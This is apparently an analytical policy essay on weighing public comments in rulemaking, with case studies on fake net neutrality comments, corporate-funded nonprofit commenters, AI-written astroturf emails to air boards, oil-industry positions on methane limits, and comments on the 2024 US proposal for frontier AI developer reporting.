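### Who wrote the fake comments

New York Attorney General Letitia James published the results of an investigation in May 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, attributes nearly all the fake comments to three sources.

| Source | Side | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
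| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
| One 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| Unidentified, many with addresses outside the US | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

More of the fake comments therefore opposed repeal than supported it. The rest of the docket, a little over 4 million comments, was less than a fifth of the total.

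Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, paid $4.2 million for the industry's campaign, or about 50 cents a comment. According to Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, the group aimed to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One industry executive, a former FCC chairman, told the group's leaders in an email that Pai could then talk about how many comments supported him.

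The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to place an invitation to oppose net neutrality next to offers such as discounted children's films or free trials of "male enhancement" products. By accepting, people would agree to have a comment filed in their name. About 80% of the comments were to come this way and the rest from online advertisements. But nearly every lead generator skipped the invitation and attached comments to names and addresses it already had. One used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. One comment carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

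In 2021 three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, including $3.7 million from Fluent, the largest. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, later agreed to pay $615,000. LCX and Lead ID had each independently fabricated responses for 1.5 million people. The broadband companies paid no penalty. Investigators criticised them for ignoring warning signs and hiding their role, but found no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud, and so found no breach of New York law.

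The same firms had worked on other dockets. LCX supplied fabricated responses for about 900,000 comments to the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore drilling. The FCC's docket was therefore unusual mainly for its size.

The 8.5 million comments showed that the industry was willing to spend $4.2 million to support repeal, which its lawsuit had already made easy to believe. They were no evidence about whether the rules discouraged investment, because the lead generators would have produced the same comments either way.

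### What agencies do with mass comments

The industry had some reason to think that volume would help. In 2014 the FCC proposed letting providers sell faster delivery, then changed course after a flood of comments against the idea. Balla, Beck and colleagues cite research in *Lost in the Flood?* that describes this as a surrender to mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation writes a text and its supporters submit identical or nearly identical copies. Officials also quote comment totals when it suits them. In 2015 the EPA's administrator, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported a proposed rule on protected waters, though about 90% of the comments had come from campaigns.

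Balla and colleagues then examined how EPA usually treats such campaigns. They chose EPA because it was the only agency that regularly labelled them. Their sample covers 22 significant rules from the Obama years. It includes all 1,049 campaigns on those rules and 417 comments from companies and other organisations, chosen at random with up to 20 per rule.

In its published responses, EPA mentioned about four-fifths of organisations' comments and about four-fifths of campaigns at least once. But it mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. After adjusting for length, type of sponsor and other differences, the averages were 11 and three.

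Balla and colleagues also checked whether final rules moved in the direction commenters wanted. They compared each final rule with its draft on five points: how many businesses it covered, how many activities it covered, how strict its limits were, when it took effect, and how much monitoring it required. On average, the final rule matched 42% of the changes requested in an organisation's comment and 26% of those requested by a campaign.

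The second comparison is weaker than the first. Regulated businesses wrote 81% of the organisations' comments, while groups that generally want stricter rules sponsored 68% of the campaigns, so EPA may have been responding to who was asking rather than to the form of the request. In one of the three statistical models, the gap could also have been due to chance. Still, environmental groups ran most of the campaigns, and the campaigns got less of what they asked for than industry did, even though the administration shared many of those groups' aims.

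Campaign comments average 227 words and mostly state a preference, so an agency can reasonably spend less time on them. Marcum and Paine, former officials who had to read and answer comments, make this point in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). They argue that a high count can roughly measure public feeling but can hide the few comments with information that would improve the rule. Dockets rarely reach 100,000 comments, though two recent ones, on federal research grants and the census, passed that mark.

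Six weeks after James published her findings, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). The recommendation treats these three kinds of comment separately because a campaign of identical letters can be genuine. It advises agencies to use software that groups duplicates. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* adds that agencies should welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of thousands of copies. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) also mentions reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated submissions, and protection for people whose names others have misused.

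These measures make a docket easier to read, but they are only recommendations. Grouping duplicates also can't reveal forgeries, because 1,000 copies of a letter look the same whether or not the people named agreed to send them.

### Real organisations with hidden donors

Forged names can be detected by telephoning the people named. It is harder to discover that a company gave money to a charity that later supported the company in a docket, because the charity is real and the gift is legal. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues searched for such ties across federal rulemaking between 2003 and 2016.

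The researchers began with 1,397 of the largest US companies and found charitable foundations linked to 532 of them. Foundations must list their grants above $5,000 on a public tax form, along with each recipient's name, city and state. The researchers matched these recipients to a register of nonprofits, then used software to match both companies and nonprofits to the names on comments. They found 11,002 nonprofits that had received a grant from one of the foundations and had commented at least once.

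A company and a nonprofit were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule in a given year if the company's foundation had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before. This compares each pair with itself at other times, so permanent shared interests, such as Bayer's and a medical charity's interest in health rules, can't explain the increase. The increase was 46% after also accounting for how active each company and nonprofit was in each year. In that test, donations made the year after a comment had no such link.

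The increase is from a very low base, as a given company and nonprofit comment on the same rule in only 0.175% of possible cases. But there are many possible pairs, and on the most significant rules, agencies received three comments from nonprofits with a financial tie to a commenting company for every five from companies. About half of those nonprofits had received money recently.

The researchers then compared the texts, using a method that gives more weight to rare words. After a recent donation, the donor's and recipient's comments were 6.1% of a standard deviation more alike than that pair's comments usually were. This change is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in who comments. Because similar words can express opposite views, the researchers also compared how negative the comments were, and found no sign that donors were funding their opponents.

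Finally, they looked at the discussion that agencies publish with a final rule to explain their decisions and answer comments. The discussion was 16% of a standard deviation closer to a company's comment when a nonprofit it had recently funded had also commented. At agencies that regularly name commenters, the company also received 33% more citations. Adjusting for the company's lobbying spending made no difference.

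These results concern the agency's explanation, not the binding text. Love's study of federal rules found that agencies often cite comments without acting on them, so the results are not proof that the rules changed. At the least, they suggest that a funded ally helps a company get the agency's attention.

The pattern may arise because nonprofits change their position in return for money, or because companies fund nonprofits that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations, but they collected cases that look like the first. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it supported the utility before the state regulator with comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The regulator later cited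 those comments when it cut energy-saving goals by 90%. The branch's director later said that the branch had to support the utilities if it wanted the money.

The FCC had already received comments from groups with undisclosed funding when AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile. A homeless shelter in Louisiana, an employment agency in Michigan for people with special needs, and the gay rights group GLAAD wrote in support of the deal without mentioning that AT&T's foundation had funded them. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the press reported the connection.

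The second explanation fits other cases better. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing and credit for low-income families. The next year both objected to a rule that would have encouraged large down payments on mortgages. Greenlining had its own obvious reason to object, because its clients couldn't afford large down payments.

### Why an apparent ally becomes weak evidence

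Even if companies only fund groups that already agree with them, the funding can mislead officials. Suppose 20 consumer groups follow a proposal. Four support it and 16 oppose it, but only a quarter of each side can afford to comment. The docket would then contain one comment in favour and four against. If a company pays for all four supporters to comment, the docket will contain four on each side. No group has lied or changed its mind, but an official who treats the comments as a fair sample will conclude that consumer groups are evenly divided.

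If the money does buy opinions, the letters are even weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a consumer group's signature raised an official's confidence in an amendment from 50% to 86%. With a hidden donor, the group might sign with probability 0.8 whether the amendment was good or bad. If the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the group has such a donor, its signature raises the official's confidence only to 68%.

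That loss falls on honest groups too, because an official who can't tell which groups have taken money has to discount them all. A disclosure rule therefore helps independent groups by letting them show that they have no donor with a stake in the proposal.

Such a rule is needed because officials are unlikely to find the ties themselves. Chicago Booth quotes the researchers' description of corporate grants as "virtually undetectable" to officials without detailed data. The researchers' own data are also incomplete, because the foundations' forms don't show direct gifts from a company or its executives. Companies most eager to hide a payment would probably use one of those routes.

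Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3% of corporate giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to about 35% of what companies spend on federal lobbying.

### Comments from AI platforms and without consent

Lead generators in 2017 mostly reused a limited stock of text, which made their comments easier to spot. Language models removed that limit. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* describes how a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write nearly 1,000 comments and submitted them to a Medicaid docket in 2019.

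In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It normally receives a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing individual letters instead of form letters. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and the consultant who ran it would not say who had paid for it.

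The district's cybersecurity staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them. With only five replies, the share of false messages could statistically be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A hundred replies would have narrowed the range to about 10 percentage points either way and taken little effort compared with two years of work on the rules.

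The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue. The consultant also pointed out that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Those organisations were better evidence of opposition than the emails, because the board could check that they existed and ask them why they objected.

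CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) describes a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed coalition used another platform, Speak4, to email members of the regional air board. At least ten of the emails were sent in people's names without their consent. Legislators asked the state's attorney general to investigate the use of such platforms. According to California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, constituents in North Carolina have also told local officials that they did not send messages about gas projects that came through CiviClick.

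California's legislature responded with SB 1159, which became law in September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the Act excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" in several laws on public participation, including the open meetings and public records laws. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows no votes against it on final passage in either chamber. But the messages in the South Coast case were sent in people's names, so excluding AI systems would not obviously have disqualified them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition also argued that the bill put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

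The British government did better by screening responses before it counted them. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes press coverage of a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 consultation on disposable vapes. The health department identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, almost all of them from bots that opposed restrictions. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If every fraudulent response had opposed the plans, an unscreened count would have put support at about 19%.

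### Checking names and disclosing donors

Officials can learn almost nothing about what a rule would do by counting the comments in an open docket, and the count needs checking before it can be used even as a measure of opinion. Genuine form letters are different from forgeries, though. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warned in 2021 that agencies might come to treat mass comments from real people as a nuisance, which would most harm communities that already have little influence. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that borrowed wording is no reason to dismiss a comment, since companies also pay professionals to write theirs.

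Both are right about what people are entitled to have officials hear. But for an official estimating a rule's costs or benefits, 50,000 genuine copies of a letter contain one argument, along with evidence that many people care about it. The official should answer the argument once and record the number of copies separately.

Comments that companies sign themselves are less prone to these problems. A regulator can confirm with one telephone call that a named AI developer filed a comment, and can estimate how much the rule would cost it. The regulator can't judge the financial stake of a think tank or consumer group without knowing who funds it.

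An agency could ask every organisation that comments whether it has received money in the past two years from any company with a stake in the proposal. Two years would cover the period in which Bertrand and colleagues found the strongest link between donations and comments. The answer shouldn't disqualify anyone, since Greenlining might well have objected to the mortgage rule without Bank of America's money. Officials would use the answers to see how many independent opinions the docket contains.

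If an agency requires commenters to disclose their funding, a large trade association has staff to trace it, but a charity with two employees may decide that commenting isn't worth the trouble. The agency would then lose some of the independent opinions it wants. Exempting gifts under $5,000, the level at which foundations already report grants, would help. Disclosure also wouldn't protect a group from a donor who punishes it for what it says. A Missouri branch of the NAACP lost its funding from Peabody Coal after it criticised fossil fuels in comments to EPA.

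Requiring proof of identity would have a bigger drawback, because it would exclude people who comment anonymously. Many of the individuals who answered Australia's consultation on AI did so. An engineer who knows that a developer's safety tests are worthless may be willing to tell a regulator only anonymously. The agency can treat such a comment as a lead and check its claims about the tests, without counting it as evidence of public opinion.

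## Methane limits, with large and small oil producers on different sides

Oil companies filed comments on US methane limits under their own names, and from 2018 several of the largest took the opposite side from most small producers. An official could have concluded that the limits would cost small producers more, or that large ones wanted to drive them out of business. Later evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second.

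Methane, the main component of natural gas, leaks from valves, tanks and pipes, and some equipment vents it by design. Over 20 years it heats the atmosphere more than 80 times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Proposal Guts Methane Pollution Rule* (2026).

### Ten years of reversals

In June 2016, EPA finished the first federal methane limits for the oil and gas industry, which covered only sites built or modified after September 2015. Operators had to look for leaks twice a year at well sites and four times a year at compressor stations, which push gas through pipelines. Under the Clean Air Act, setting these limits also required EPA to regulate existing sites later. NRDC's *Fine Print Shows Exxon Wants Weaker EPA Methane Limits* attributes more than 90% of the industry's pollution to those older sites, so most companies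 had more at stake in the later rule than in this one.

The Trump administration proposed in October 2018 to cut inspections to once a year and double the time allowed for repairs. In September 2019 it proposed to drop the methane limits, arguing that limits on other pollutants already controlled methane. EPA adopted the second proposal in August 2020 and eased other requirements in a separate rule that September. In 2021 Congress overturned the August rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel a recent regulation. In March 2024 EPA published a stricter rule for both new and existing sites.

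The second Trump administration is now weakening that rule. ProPublica reports that EPA repealed the finding that its power to limit greenhouse gases rested on, but chose to revise the methane rules instead of scrapping them, and postponed many deadlines. In October 2026 it proposed separate standards for different kinds of well. One option would separate "marginal" wells, which produce no more than 15 barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas per day, from the rest. EPA would also end a programme that certifies outside monitors to report very large leaks. Comments are due by 18 December 2026 (Inquisitr, *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal*, 2026).

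### Who filed in 2015 and 2019

In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos (2025) followed the industry's positions from 2014 to 2021 through public comments, internal company documents and 71 confidential interviews. Drahos lists comments from 39 companies and 24 trade associations on the 2015 proposal. The associations and more than 30 companies opposed it or asked for something weaker. Shell and BP both filed comments, but none of the largest oil companies publicly supported the limits.

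The docket made the industry look more united than it was. A few companies wanted federal limits and said so privately to regulators or their associations. They kept quiet in public because other companies treated dissenters as "heretics". Chief executives called one another to complain, and associations could exclude a dissenting company from their discussions.

Drahos lists only 13 companies that commented on the 2019 proposal to drop the limits, and 11 of them, including ExxonMobil, Shell, BP, Total and Equinor, supported federal methane regulation. Small firms that had written in 2015, such as Trilogy Operating and Big Star Oil & Gas, did not file again under their own names. Fifteen associations also filed comments, and the industry's associations almost unanimously backed deregulation. An official's view of whether the industry wanted to keep the limits would therefore have depended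 on whether they counted companies or associations.

The associations' comments also overlapped. In *Independent Producers Comments on 9-24-2019 VOC Proposal*, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and 18 other groups jointly asked EPA to rescind the methane requirements. Seven of those groups also filed their own comments, according to Drahos's list.

Size did not perfectly predict a company's side. *New companies oppose methane rollbacks but industry divide remains*, by the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigned for the limits, describes Chevron as in effect siding with the trade associations. Smaller companies that opposed the rollback included Jonah Energy, which already inspected its sites every month. A trade association official told Drahos that large companies found federal regulation easy to support "because they were already doing it". A company's current practices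 may therefore be a better guide than its size to how much a rule would affect it, as with AI developers that already run the tests a rule would require.

### What ExxonMobil supported

ExxonMobil's letter of December 2018 shows how little a name and a headline can reveal. The company wrote that it supported federal methane standards for new and existing sites, and Houston Chronicle's *Exxon urges EPA to maintain methane rules* (2018) reported this as a defence of the Obama-era policy. But in the same letter ExxonMobil endorsed the comments of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's largest trade association. *The ExxonMobil Statement on Proposed Methane Standards* (2019), by the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), points out that ExxonMobil and the API both favoured annual inspections, which would have halved the number of inspections at well sites.

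ExxonMobil wanted EPA to keep regulating methane directly and API didn't, an important disagreement that EDF acknowledged at the time. So ExxonMobil supported a federal limit, but one weaker than the limit in force. Drahos cautions that companies in these years mostly took positions on whether federal limits should exist, which left it unclear how strict a limit they would accept.

### The Institute's changing position

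The American Petroleum Institute (API) told EPA in 2015 that regulating methane directly was unlawful and unnecessary, and it supported the Trump administration's rollback. In *NSPS OOOOa Public Hearing Statement* (Todd, 2019), an API adviser said the group spoke for more than 600 members, from large integrated companies to service firms. Those members included ExxonMobil, Shell and BP, which had publicly taken a different position. One executive told Drahos that the dispute "almost broke up API".

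On 21 January 2021, the day after Joe Biden became president, API's chief executive, Sommers, declared its support for direct regulation of methane at new and existing sites in *API Stands Ready to Work with Biden Administration on Methane Regulation* (2021). API told its executives in an *Executive Update* (2021), which a congressional inquiry later released, that the new position could increase public confidence and would improve API's chance of "a seat at the table".

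API still backed the rollback in August 2020 and changed its position after the administration changed, although its members' wells were much the same. Its position was therefore poor evidence of what methane limits would cost, because it reflected what the members could agree to say in public under a particular administration. An official reading only API's letter in 2019 could not have known that some of its largest members disagreed, or, from its position in 2021, which members would still have preferred no limits.

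API's detailed objections were more useful. In 2023 it urged EPA to finalise the stricter rule with modifications. A month after the final version appeared, API and another association petitioned for changes. In response, EPA (2024) agreed to reconsider how operators must monitor the gas they burn in flares and when they may burn gas temporarily. An engineer can check whether a flare monitor works as the rule assumes, whichever company raises the problem.

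The industry's later lobbying suggests that its support for regulation had narrow limits. *‘And Not Much More’*, published in September 2026 by the watchdog group Fieldnotes, counted at least 38 discussions of methane rules between EPA and the industry in the administration's first year. It found that most companies now want to keep some federal rules, but without strict requirements or outside monitoring. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claims that all producers, from the largest to families with one well, had called the 2024 rule unworkable. Even if that is true, they didn't necessarily all want the same changes.

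### When a large producer gains from a costly rule

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises competitors' costs enough to push up the market price. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Its rivals only need to produce less, not go out of business.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how a company that benefits from regulation might find allies. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons while serving both groups. In the methane dispute, environmental groups would be the Baptists and the large oil companies the bootleggers.

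Inspecting a well for leaks costs about the same no matter how much oil it produces. Suppose inspections and repairs cost $4,000 a year at every well, and every well earns a profit of $5 a barrel before that expense.

| Barrels a day | Barrels a year | Inspection cost per barrel | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73,000 | 5.5 cents | $365,000 | $361,000 |
| 15 | 5,475 | 73 cents | $27,375 | $23,375 |
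| 2 | 730 | $5.48 | $3,650 | A loss of $350 |

At these figures, any well producing less than about 2.2 barrels a day would lose money, so the owner of the smallest well would do better to close it. The owner of the largest well would gain from the rule if closures raised the price of oil by more than 5.5 cents a barrel.

EPA's forecast helps test whether a rise that large is plausible. The agency expects its 2026 proposal to add 210 million barrels to US oil production, which implies that the stricter rule would have kept about that much off the market. Spread over ten years, this is roughly 0.06% of world consumption. If a 1% cut in supply raises the price by 1% to 2%, a $70 barrel would cost 4 to 8 cents more. The owner of the largest well would lose up to 1.5 cents a barrel or gain up to 2.5 cents, so any gain from that well would be less than $2,000 a year.

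These figures are rough, and a large company might gain in other ways, for example by buying leases cheaply from producers that fail. Natural gas prices may also respond more than oil prices, because less gas moves between continents. But higher oil prices alone would give ExxonMobil little reason to support methane limits.

Some executives at rival companies told Drahos that the majors (the largest international oil companies) wanted to use the limits for "culling the herd". People at the companies that supported federal limits denied this, but their denial is weak evidence because they would have been unlikely to admit it. Critics make a similar accusation against large AI developers.

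ExxonMobil's letter is better evidence. A company that wanted to burden small producers would be expected to ask for more inspections, but ExxonMobil backed fewer. Some utilities that buy natural gas, including Exelon and PG&E, also asked EPA to keep the limits, although they would pay more if gas became scarce. Their request is weaker evidence because utilities can often pass fuel costs on to customers.

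### Protecting the market for natural gas

The majors had another commercial reason to want limits on everyone. They were selling natural gas as a cleaner fuel than coal, and methane leaks undermined that claim. A company could not protect the claim by fixing only its own leaks, because customers and politicians judged the whole industry. Shell's US president said in 2019 that any methane emissions harmed the company because they hurt "the reputation of natural gas". BP argued that voluntary action by several companies was not enough. DuPont had also wanted limits on CFCs to bind its competitors, although it was giving up its product and the oil companies wanted to keep selling theirs.

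Investors also pressed the major oil companies. In August 2019, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion in assets asked oil and gas companies to support continued federal regulation. Small private producers had no such shareholders, and investor groups largely ignored them. Other companies, such as the pipeline operator Dominion, wanted one national standard instead of different state rules.

Drahos concludes that reputation and pressure from investors and campaigners mattered most, though falling costs made support easier. The timing fits this conclusion, because large companies already had lower costs per barrel in 2015, when none of them publicly supported the limits. But the interviews took place between 2022 and 2024, and people tend to remember their employer's motives favorably.

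If Drahos is right, the split between large and small companies was weaker evidence about cost than it looked. Investors would have pressed ExxonMobil and ignored a family-owned producer even if the limits had cost both the same per barrel. An official needed another reason to think the burden fell on small producers, and the fixed cost of an inspection was one.

### The small wells' share of the methane

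Small producers' objections pointed to a real burden. EPA counts about 783,000 of the more than 990,000 US oil and gas wells (79%) as marginal. Lee Fuller of the IPAA told the Washington Examiner that larger companies tend not to keep low-output wells, so the cost falls mainly on the smallest producers. EPA now says that the 2024 standards would have forced many existing sites to close, particularly marginal wells. EPA has reason to stress this because it is trying to weaken the rule, but a fixed cost would be expected to hit low-output wells hardest.

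Some of these wells belong to large companies such as Diversified, which built its business by buying old, low-output wells. EDF's *As oil and gas industry gathers in Houston, companies show historic levels* lists Diversified among the large operators that filed no comment on the stricter rule, so an official could not have learned its view from the docket.

EPA's totals also don't show how the costs divide between firms. The agency puts the cost of the 2024 rule at $18 billion and the savings from its 2026 proposal at $45 billion. A revision can't save more than the rule costs, so the two figures must measure different things. According to Union of Concerned Scientists' *ExxonMobil, BP, Shell Oppose Methane Regulation Rollback*, EPA's administrator put the savings from the 2019 proposal far lower, at $17 million to $19 million a year. That proposal dealt with new sites, which again suggests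 that small producers mainly feared the extension to old ones.

But the same wells emit a large share of the methane. The Center for Biological Diversity, which opposes the 2026 proposal, says they yield about 7% of US oil and gas and around half of the emissions. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* (Omara et al., 2022) combined measurements from many sites and similarly estimated that these wells emit roughly half of the methane that escapes from well sites, with a range of 37% to 75%. That estimate excludes pipelines and processing plants, so the wells' share of the whole industry's methane is lower.

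Both sides can use these numbers. If marginal wells produce 7% of the output and emit half of the methane, they leak about 13 times as much per barrel as other wells. But there are so many of them that the average marginal well leaks only about a quarter as much as the average larger well. Inspecting a marginal well will therefore usually prevent less pollution for the same money.

Suppose a marginal well leaks 4 tonnes of methane a year, a larger well leaks 16, and a $4,000 inspection programme at each well would halve its leak. Preventing a tonne would then cost $2,000 at the marginal well and $500 at the larger one, before counting the value of the gas saved. The rule is worth applying to both wells if a tonne of methane does $3,000 of harm, only to the larger well if it does $1,000, and to neither if it does $300.

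Economists and climate scientists have to estimate the harm from methane, and neither ExxonMobil's support for the limits nor the small producers' opposition is evidence about it. The amount of harm was disputed in 2019 too. *Comments on EPA's Proposed Rule* (2019), from the research institute Resources for the Future, examined the interim value that EPA had used for the climate benefits the rollback would give up.

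The middle case, in which EPA inspects larger wells and mostly spares marginal ones, resembles the first option in the agency's 2026 proposal. The IPAA praised relief for low-production wells in 2020. World Oil's *IPAA backs bill targeting methane rules for marginal wells* (2026) reports that the group supported a bill in May 2026 to ease requirements for marginal wells and give states more oversight. EPA could also look for a cheaper way to inspect these wells. BP told the agency in 2019 that drones had increased the number of wells it could survey in a day. If drones cut the cost of inspecting a marginal well from $4,000 to $1,500, preventing a tonne of methane emissions there would cost $750.

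## The 2024 proposal to make frontier AI developers report to the US government

In September 2024, the US government proposed to collect regular reports from frontier AI developers. The rule would have covered so few companies that an official could have contacted them all in a day, yet much of the industry's response came from trade associations. By contrast, many of the largest oil companies commented on methane limits under their own names.

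The proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks threatening security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence. BIS wanted to know whether military suppliers could get such models, whether the models were reliable and secure, and what hostile users might do with them.

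### What developers would have had to report

The text in the Federal Register (2024) set two triggers for reporting. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The other was possession of a computing cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that peak would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, or in about five weeks at a third of the peak. The second trigger therefore covered anyone with the hardware to train such a model quickly, whether or not they planned to.

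A company above either threshold would have emailed the Bureau every quarter, listing the relevant activities it planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover four topics:

- training activities, and how the company protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them
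- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the company's safety measures
- anything else that bore on the models' safety and reliability or on national security

The proposal required no tests and set no safety standard, so a developer that had run no red-team tests would have had no results to report. A company whose activities fell below the thresholds would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

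The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses. In January 2024 it had sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models, so some of the companies the rule would cover had already answered similar questions.

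### Who filed

The Bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024. The law firm Hinckley Allen counted only 50 and expected a final rule within months. An official could read 50 comments in a few days, unlike the more than 22 million filed in the net neutrality docket.

Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, each filed a comment under its own name. Both promote open-source AI, and neither was an obvious candidate for the Bureau's list of covered firms.

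Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta were more obvious candidates to comment, but none seems to have published a letter. They may still have filed one, since companies don't have to publicise their letters. Commenters who filed a public version could also give the Bureau a confidential one, so officials may have known more about the large developers' views than outsiders did.

Three trade associations filed on the last day. CCIA, which filed *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, represents computer, internet and telecoms companies. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) represents nearly 400 companies in publishing, education technology, financial information and software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) represents businesses of every kind. Even if all 15 companies in the Bureau's highest estimate belonged to SIIA, they would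 have made up less than 4% of its members.

Regulators can learn more from the content of SIIA's letter than from the name on it. SIIA asked the Bureau to revise its questions about a "pause" in developing or releasing a model, the role of outside evaluators, and benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's ability. None of these is on the proposed rule's list of topics. The questions probably come from the January survey, which suggests that a company that had received the survey helped with the letter. If so, at least part of the letter reflected a covered developer's experience, even though no developer signed it.

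Several think tanks and advocacy groups commented too. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a technology policy think tank, saw value in collecting the information but disliked the thresholds. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted people outside the companies to have a role. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. Chaudhry's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, called the rule a promising first step. Palisade Research, which also worries about severe risks, asked for stronger requirements.

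### Requests that a "for" or "against" column would hide

None of these commenters whose requests are public rejected reporting outright, so sorting them as "for" or "against" would have put nearly all of them under "for", even though their requests differed a great deal.

| Commenter | When developers should report | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | Exemption from public records requests, clearer instructions |
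| CCIA | Once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions | Exemption from public records requests, secure submission, a standard way to count computation |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | Fewer questions, secure submission, room to explain answers |
| Mozilla | No change to the schedule | Guidance for open-source projects, a review of thresholds every six months |
| Center for Data Innovation | No change to the schedule | Thresholds based on performance, adjustments for open-source models |
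| IAPS | Quarterly, plus extra reports when needed | Voluntary reports from staff and outsiders, sharing with other bodies |
| Palisade Research | Quarterly, plus notice of dangerous advances within five days | Protected channel for staff, regular staff interviews, forecasts of capabilities |
| Chaudhry, for the Future of Life Institute | Quarterly, plus notice of unforeseen behaviour within a week | Raw test data, profiles of testers, a registry of advanced chips |

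The less frequent reporting that the associations requested could have left the Bureau with little or no advance notice of some training runs. Suppose a developer decides in February to train a model from August to November. Under the Bureau's schedule, the developer would disclose the plan in April, four months before training began. With one report each January and the same six-month horizon, the Bureau would learn of the model the following January, after training had finished. With reports in January and July, it would get a few weeks' notice.

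The associations complained mainly about the work of answering detailed questions, and the safety groups about the government learning of developments too late. The Bureau could have given both sides much of what they wanted by asking for a full set of answers once a year and a short notice whenever a company planned a new training run or found an unexpected dangerous capability. CCIA had suggested something similar for existing models and clusters, with companies confirming that these were still operating instead of reporting them in detail again.

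Changing the threshold would have been harder. The Center for Data Innovation argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less computation may be more capable and more dangerous. It wanted the Bureau to use performance instead. But a developer can report its planned computation in advance and can measure performance only once a model exists, so a rule based on performance alone would have lost most of the early warning.

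SIIA and the Future of Life Institute disagreed about test results. SIIA wanted companies to be able to explain their answers and the Bureau to collect only the data it needed. It also thought the Bureau should ask whether a developer had the right safeguards, without focusing on whether it would pause. The institute's Chaudhry wanted the raw data, including the odd results that companies tend to leave out of their averages. A single rare result can matter a lot when the risk is a biological attack. But raw results on biological weapons would also be the most damaging to leak, so SIIA's concern about security was at least partly legitimate.

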